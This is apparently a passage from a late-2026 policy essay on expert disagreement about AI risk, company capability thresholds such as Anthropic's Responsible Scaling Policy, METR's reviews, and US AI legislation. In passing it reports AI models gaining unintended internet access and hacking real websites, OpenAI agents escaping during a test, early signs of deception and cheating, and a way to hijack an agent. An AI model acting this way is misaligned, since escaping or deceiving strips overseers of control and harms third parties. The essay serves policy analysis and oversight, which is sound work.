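The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the more distant future, had more support. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population.

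Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, so these percentages deserve little weight. They do suggest that "sceptic" is a misleading label for people who mostly expect the danger to come later and society to have more time to respond.

The final explanation was that the groups have different general worldviews. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. More forecasting questions about AI won't do much to settle a disagreement over how far to trust theory.

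The two groups may disagree less about policy than about probabilities. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 32% for the concerned group. One sceptic thought policy should be the same whether the chance of such a disaster was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. In the earlier worked example, this would mean that the person thinks the loss from waiting could be much more than 100, which makes preparation worthwhile at a lower probability.

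The study included only 22 people, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. Most of the forecasts on cruxes also took only ten minutes each. But a little more conversation seems unlikely to have resolved the participants' disagreement.

### Two camps that agreed about the next few years

Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, both attended CSET's July 2025 workshop on automated AI research. They and Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini later brought the two camps together and drafted a joint essay for Asterisk, which both camps revised until it represented their views.

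The essay's predictions can now be compared with a year of events.

| Shared prediction | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course. AI had passed the expert level on RE-Bench, one of the tests named, by the end of 2025. |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Plausible. The best models still answer easy questions inconsistently. |
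| Until strong AGI arrives, AI won't work alone for long periods | Looking weak. In AISI's hardest cyber range, a typical successful run took about 15 hours. |
| Automating parts of AI research will speed up progress, but not dramatically | Unclear. METR's estimate for Anthropic is a doubling, which may or may not count as dramatic. |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but one camp has become less confident. |
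| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | Holding so far. |
| In early 2029, AI won't be able to discover new science independently | Already wrong for mathematics, on most readings. |

Neither camp expected that by early 2029 AI could do mathematics at the level of the proof djbinder reported, and it arrived more than two years sooner. A strict reader could say the prediction still stands, because the essay doesn't define "independently" and the proof involved a person as well as AI, but that seems like a technicality. The prediction has held up better outside mathematics, since reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote in the second CRUX study.

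Both camps made the same mistake, which shows that opponents can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. They also agree less about timing than they did. In the essay, the *AI 2027* forecasters only barely agreed that strong AGI would come after 2028. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The policies they agreed on have held up better. Both camps wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and a ban on letting current AI control critical systems on its own. These policies are useful whichever camp is right. Both also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, but disagreed about whether other controls would be enough without a solution.

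### What a distinguishing measure would have to do

The essay ended with a wish for measures that would show which camp's forecast was coming true, and a promise that the two camps would keep working on some. Ordinary benchmarks can't show this, because both camps expect AI to saturate them. The camps disagree about how well high scores translate into useful work.

CRUX, whose members include Kapoor and Narayanan, looks like an attempt at this kind of measure. Its trials directly test what benchmark scores leave uncertain. But a trial can favour one camp only if the two camps expected different results. In 2025 both camps expected that AI would not be able to do independent science for several years, so the rejected papers are consistent with both views.

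Before the second trial, the researchers asked their collaborators what they expected. It would help more if each camp published its own probability of success before every trial. If one camp gave 60% and the other 15%, a success would multiply the odds of the first camp's view against the second's by four. If both gave 30%, a success would leave those odds unchanged, however impressive the agent's work was.

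### Why shared evidence can leave a gap

People can accept the same evidence and interpret it in the same way without moving closer to agreement. Suppose a test for dangerous behaviour has an 80% chance of coming out positive if powerful AI is coming soon and is dangerous, and a 10% chance otherwise. A sceptic initially gives the dangerous scenario a 2% chance, and a worried expert gives it 40%. By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies both experts' odds of danger by 80/10, or 8.

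| | Sceptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2% (odds of 1 to 49) | 40% (odds of 2 to 3) |
| After a positive result | 14% (8 to 49) | 84% (16 to 3) |
| After a negative result | 0.5% | 13% |

The worried expert's odds were about 33 times the sceptic's before the test and remain so afterwards. A positive result widens the gap between their probabilities from 38 to 70 percentage points, while a negative one narrows it to about 12. Blake and Yael's estimates showed the same pattern.

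The test can still change which option people prefer. In the earlier example, the expected loss at a probability *p* was 100*p* for waiting, 2 + 38*p* for preparing and 30 − 5*p* for restricting. At 2%, the sceptic prefers waiting, which has an expected loss of 2.0, compared with 2.8 for preparing. At 14%, the sceptic prefers preparing, because its expected loss is 7.3, compared with 14.0 for waiting.

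A test is worth the chance that it changes a decision, multiplied by how much the change saves:

- The sceptic expects a positive result with probability 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.4%. Switching from waiting to preparing would then save 6.7, so the test is worth about 0.8.
- The worried expert expects a positive result with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%. Switching from preparing to restricting would then save 8.2, so the test is worth about 3.1.

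A negative result changes neither expert's choice, so it adds nothing to these values. Both should be willing to pay for a test that costs 0.5, but only the worried expert should pay for one that costs 2. After a positive result, they still want different policies because the worried expert switches to restricting. But both now prefer preparing to waiting, which may be enough agreement for a government to begin.

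All this assumes they agree on how reliable the test is, and in practice they often won't. If the sceptic thought the test also came out positive in 60% of safe worlds, a positive result would raise the sceptic's estimate only from 2% to 2.6%. That is still below the 3% or so at which preparing becomes better than waiting, so the test could not change the sceptic's decision.

Participants in the adversarial collaboration had this kind of disagreement. One sceptic pointed out that an AI might meet the conditions of the best crux in a weak form that posed little danger. A positive result would even have reassured some of the concerned group, because it would show that testers could catch the behaviour in time. Agreeing on a test's error rates before running it is difficult, but it would prevent some of these arguments.

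### RAND's three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes about when and how quickly AI will transform society, and they discuss what evidence might resolve each one.

| Crux | Question | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will scaling up today's methods be enough to reach AGI? | Whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle truly unfamiliar problems |
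| Diffusion | How quickly would AI with AGI-level abilities change the economy? | Possibly only seeing how far more capable systems cope with obstacles to adoption |
| Takeoff | How quickly will AI improve after it matches people at key cognitive tasks? | How much of AI research AI does, and whether research speeds up as a result |

The takeoff question looks the easiest to make progress on because AI companies already have much of the evidence. METR's study of Anthropic showed that outsiders can examine at least some of it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a trusted consortium could share such data with regulators or independent evaluators. They also warn that more automation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because companies may need it just to maintain their previous pace.

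People also use "takeoff" in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it by the time AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If AI improved enormously inside a company but wasn't yet widely used, that could be a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition before any effect appeared in economic figures.

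The capability question is harder to resolve because both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising. That would require a test that distinguishes real understanding of new problems from skilful variation on old ones, and researchers don't yet know how to build one.

Diffusion may be the hardest of the three to resolve in advance. Rapid adoption with little effect on productivity is consistent with AI spreading slowly, but also with the early stage of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising before a new technology pays off. Researchers can't tell the two apart from these figures until the gains have had time to appear.

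These questions would help an official decide whether powerful AI is years or decades away, but none is directly about danger. The adversarial collaboration found that economic growth and many advances in capability did little to change estimates of the risk of catastrophe. A government that wants to know how dangerous AI is should therefore also fund tests of how AI systems behave, such as whether they seek power or resist being shut down.

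### Stating the disagreement for governments

Most officials will never take part in an exercise like these, so they need a reliable account of where experts agree. The *International AI Safety Report* is the most ambitious attempt to provide one. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Its writers included Kapoor, and its senior advisers included Narayanan as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are far more worried about advanced AI. Lifland was an informal reviewer. The report lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated expert advisers.

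Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and they state that their report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, any contributor or any government. This makes it easier for people with opposing views to take part, but it also means readers can infer little about what someone believes from seeing them listed as a contributor.

The report separates well-documented harms from more speculative ones well. It describes the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity as robust, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Sceptics and worried experts should both be able to accept that distinction.

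It treats disagreement less consistently, but at its best it gives numbers. Experts in a pilot study gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. From these figures, an official can see how far apart the groups are and what event would bring them closer.

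Bengio and colleagues usually write only that experts disagree, without estimating how many take each side. They also call all four OECD scenarios for 2030 plausible without assigning them probabilities. Ministers can therefore cite whichever scenario supports the policy they already want, such as stalled progress to justify doing nothing or accelerating progress to justify emergency measures.

The report also becomes outdated quickly. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and extrapolates that, by 2027, AI might complete software tasks lasting several hours with 80% reliability. METR already measured a task length of 3.1 hours at that reliability in May 2026.

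The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has a similar purpose. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, it has 40 members from all five UN regions. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, so their agreement about the evidence dilemma is less convincing than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

Broad wording can also make experts seem to agree more than they do. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science currently can't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% could both sign that statement.

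These reports may do more to narrow the disagreement by recording what AI systems do. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and the article mentions early signs of deception and cheating. The sceptics in the 2023 study wanted demonstrations of this kind, although they wanted them to show serious danger as well as bad behaviour. Future editions could also ask experts on each side what they expect AI systems to do by the next edition, then report who was right.

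## How measurements trigger action in company policies and law

People who disagree about which capabilities AI will develop, and when, can still agree on what to do if a particular one appears. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated safety measure if a model reaches a stated capability, for example to guard the model more closely once it can help a novice make a biological weapon. A sceptic who thinks that capability is far off can accept the promise because it requires little until then, and someone who expects it next year gets a safeguard without first having to persuade the sceptic.

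Keeping a promise to act on measurements is hard. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In May 2025 it began to release models with filters against biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the models were capable enough to need them. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, and about 133 million went unfiltered.

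### Four kinds of trigger

A rule can take effect when a developer uses a certain amount of computing power, when a model passes a test, when somebody judges the risk to be high enough, or when something goes wrong.

| Trigger | Ease of measuring | Ease of gaming | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy, even before training starts | Fairly easy near the line | Badly, because methods become more efficient |
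| Measured capability | Hard for the best models | Fairly easy, because weak testing gives low scores | Badly, because tests saturate |
| Estimated risk | Very hard | Easy, because outsiders can seldom check | Well, if the words have fixed meanings |
| Observed incidents | Easy once somebody notices | Fairly easy, by not looking or not reporting | Well, but it may come after the harm |

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training compute, the number of calculations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) × the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). Training a model with 200 billion parameters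 on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the threshold. Training it on 8 trillion tokens would take about 0.96 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold, though the model would be nearly as good.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse indicator of danger as training becomes more efficient. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with a ninth of the compute two years later. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it, so the compute rule works best as an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely.

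Capability triggers are closer to what people fear, but testing for them has problems, and a company that writes its own threshold can rewrite it. Anthropic has redefined two of its thresholds this year. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the new wording on automated research but worries about the wording on novel biological weapons. That threshold now covers only models that could replace scarce human experts, which might leave out other ways AI could help someone develop such weapons.

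Estimated risk is the most relevant of the four and the hardest to determine precisely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz points out that these ratings have no strict definitions, and that the company also retroactively changed its February rating to "low", so a rule that took effect at "low" would have applied for about six months before anyone knew.

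Incidents seem to be a more solid basis for triggering action, but a rule based on them has no effect until somebody notices the incident. In one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. According to Mowshowitz, the company discovered this only in a large review of old records, which it began after the trouble at OpenAI.

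### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company tracks this partly with CoBench, a test in which a model must find the root causes of problems its staff once solved. An unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would correspond to full replacement.

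The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend is likely to bring still more acceleration.

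"Double the rate" means making two years' progress in one. If better methods and more computing power together used to give a ninefold gain each year, double the rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year, rather than 18-fold. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough to double the rate, because research also depends on inputs such as computing power.

Anthropic describes the threshold as a possible early warning of a runaway process that would multiply effective computing power by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. A doubling of the pace would come well before that.

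In its public risk report of 14 August, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

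At 1.97 times the old pace, a year of research yields as much as 719 days did before, and at twice the old pace it yields as much as 730. No available measurement, including METR's later benchmark estimate, can detect that 11-day difference. An official told "not yet by a factor of 2" would still have concluded that the threshold had not been reached.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who works at METR, as concluding from Anthropic's policy and METR's findings that the company had crossed the threshold.

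Anthropic announced its own conclusion five days later, in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's wording changed within days.

| Date | Where | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Research is faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| 5 November | METR's review | The July models may plausibly have crossed the threshold |
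| By 8 November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it |

As Zinner explains, the last two rows can both be true even though they look contradictory, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. According to Anthropic, the decision reflected the overall pace of its research and how capable it expected later models to be, not what its existing models had done.

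The word "expect" in the policy made this possible. Including it is sensible, because a threshold that required a full year of doubled progress would trigger a year late. But it means that a forecast triggered the threshold, and that the company made this forecast about its own unreleased models with data outsiders can't see. The policy doesn't specify how likely the doubling has to be. Anthropic might have met the threshold in the summer if a 20% chance were enough, or might not have met it yet if the policy required 95%.

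### What follows from crossing it

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company planned to have several safeguards in place by then, such as ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, review of its risk reports by at least one independent expert body, and logs of all critical AI development, which other AI systems would check for problems. Based on the August report, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to completing all of these safeguards, and that they wouldn't be enough anyway.

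The policy has a stricter list of measures for the whole industry, including security that could withstand very capable attackers and a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to follow that list if other developers don't. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company gave up that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises that, if it has a model over the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

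A risk report must have an outside review if it is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the threshold. Anthropic has now decided that it has met the threshold as a company, but that its newest released model has not. The wording of this clause therefore leaves it unclear whether the next report must have an outside review, although the separate list of planned safeguards includes one.

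Anthropic also makes nearly all the decisions. It wrote the threshold, collected the data and chose what to redact. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, can demand an outside review but had not asked for one of the August report. The company consults the trust before changing the policy. By July it had changed the policy eight times, including four since February's rewrite.

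RAND's researchers prefer triggers that start a review over triggers that force a fixed response. This case partly supports them, because nobody in 2023 could have written a good rule for the situation of November 2026. But an evasive company would also want that flexibility. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to loosen a threshold if crossing it proves harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even below a threshold. He thinks they have mostly decided well so far. He would still like them to honour a threshold even when they think the crossing shouldn't count, because a promise reassures nobody if companies drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

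### Laws already on the books

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and imposes heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds for judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

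California uses compute and revenue to decide which companies are covered, and incidents to decide when they must report a problem to the state. Companies set their own capability thresholds. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, which makes voluntary promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Disclosure is most useful to a government that is still deciding what to do, and it would be a poor defence against a danger that needed a response within days.

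### What Congress is considering

The main federal bill has changed a good deal this year. A June draft would have overridden state rules, and a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July, with uniform national standards, independent audits, incident reports and duties that increased with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

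Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. As of 4 December, none of the three was law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in what would depend on measurement.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | What somebody would have to measure |
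|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Whether a particular model is dangerous enough to block |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Whether the model is safe enough to release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | How fast capabilities are growing |

Approval before release would come too late for some dangers. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 but uses it internally, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test in July. A limit on how fast capabilities grow would cover unreleased models, but it needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on its assumptions. If the legal limit were 1.5 times, whether the company had broken the law would depend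 on which assumptions were used.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the time horizons METR measures would grow about sixfold if they doubled every seven months, or 23-fold if they doubled every four. Congress also has little time left to pass the bill, because its current term ends in early January and any unpassed bill would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

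Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. This rule would also need a definition of "much stronger". The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because existing models could still help. Suppose they make research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model would make it twice as fast. During a 90-day wait, the company would do the equivalent of 153 days of research without AI, instead of 180, and would then need about two weeks to catch up. If the new model would have made research four times as fast, catching up would take about seven weeks.

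The main benefit of a 90-day wait would be time for testing, though 90 days is not long. METR published its assessment of Anthropic 85 days after it first got access, so a 60-day wait would have ended before the assessment was finished. Evaluators who already worked inside the company could start sooner. Amodei also wants such evaluators, as well as mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block risky training.

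### Testers who work for governments

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI already test frontier models. Neither began as a regulator, and both have depended on companies for access, but their results can still lead to action. For example, OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, the flaws would have let a skilled attacker take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also made changes after AISI sent more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse.

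These findings were easy to act on because they were specific, OpenAI could reproduce them, and the fixes didn't threaten its business. A finding that a model was too dangerous to use would be much harder for the company to accept. In that case, a testing body without legal powers could only advise the company, warn ministers or go public. All three federal proposals would add the power to block a model, so the quality of the tests would matter more, because a false alarm would do real damage.

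### Whether access produces evidence

Several leading AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators see how they work. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) questions whether the results will be useful, and METR's dealings with Anthropic this autumn show why. In September, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's August report for METR. The study of acceleration came out in November.

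| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it |
| Misalignment review | Only the internal risk report | Veto or redact it (it redacted nothing) |
| Study of acceleration | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information (it redacted most of the best evidence) |

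Nothing was redacted from the misalignment review, for which METR had only the report itself. Access was by far the best for the acceleration study, but its readers have to take most of the best evidence on trust.

Access still let METR report publicly that the July models might already have crossed the August threshold, which no reader of the public report could have worked out. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence, which would let legislators check METR's judgement without giving the data to competitors. Anthropic's policy also bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and reviewers are asked to comment on whether its redactions were justified. These are good rules, but a company that chooses its own reviewers will always face some doubt about why it chose them.

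### Whether the measurements change anything

A measurement is of little use if it doesn't change what anyone does. In August Anthropic reported signs of acceleration but, according to Axios, did not slow development broadly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October prospectus to mean that it would accept evaluators inside the company but slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Anthropic has since postponed its next big training run to January. The policy's main response to the threshold is a list of safeguards, however, so the threshold shouldn't be credited with the delay, which may have had other causes.

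It is best to decide how to respond to a measurement before taking it. If a regulator announced in advance that a certain result would trigger a 90-day wait, anyone could check whether the wait happened. Anthropic's new determination will be a fair test of the weaker, voluntary version of this approach. The company's next risk report should show whether the promised logs, security work and outside review exist. If they don't, the public will have learned about the acceleration without being protected.

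### Whether companies play down the danger

Before August, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The gap between the public and private versions in August is more troubling because Anthropic left out the uncertainty most relevant to the threshold.

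Yet Anthropic also published facts that made it look bad, including the missing biological filters and the hacked websites. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, came away with a moderately better opinion of it. A company determined to hide danger probably wouldn't have written that report. The more likely problem is that people under commercial pressure decide close calls in their own favour, which is easier when the threshold is exactly two and the estimate is 1.97. Publishing the estimate with its range would help more than publishing a yes or no. Liability for misleading statements, which companies already face when they sell shares to the public, would also help.

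### Whether the rules protect the leaders

Rules can also help the large companies they are supposed to restrain, because compliance costs take a larger share of smaller competitors' revenue. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and 5% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The FRONTIER Act's tiers and California's revenue threshold reduce this problem by sparing small developers the heaviest duties. But a small company can build a dangerous model if methods become cheap enough. A capability test for any model near the frontier would address that risk, provided the government paid for the first round.

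The effect of a mandatory wait depends on what each new model is compared with. If the wait applied only to a model much stronger than anything in the industry, it would hold back the leader and give competitors a chance to catch up. If it applied to any model much stronger than its own developer's last one, companies that were behind would also have to wait, even when building something the leader already had. The second rule would do much more to preserve the leader's advantage, even if both used the same tests and the same 90-day wait.
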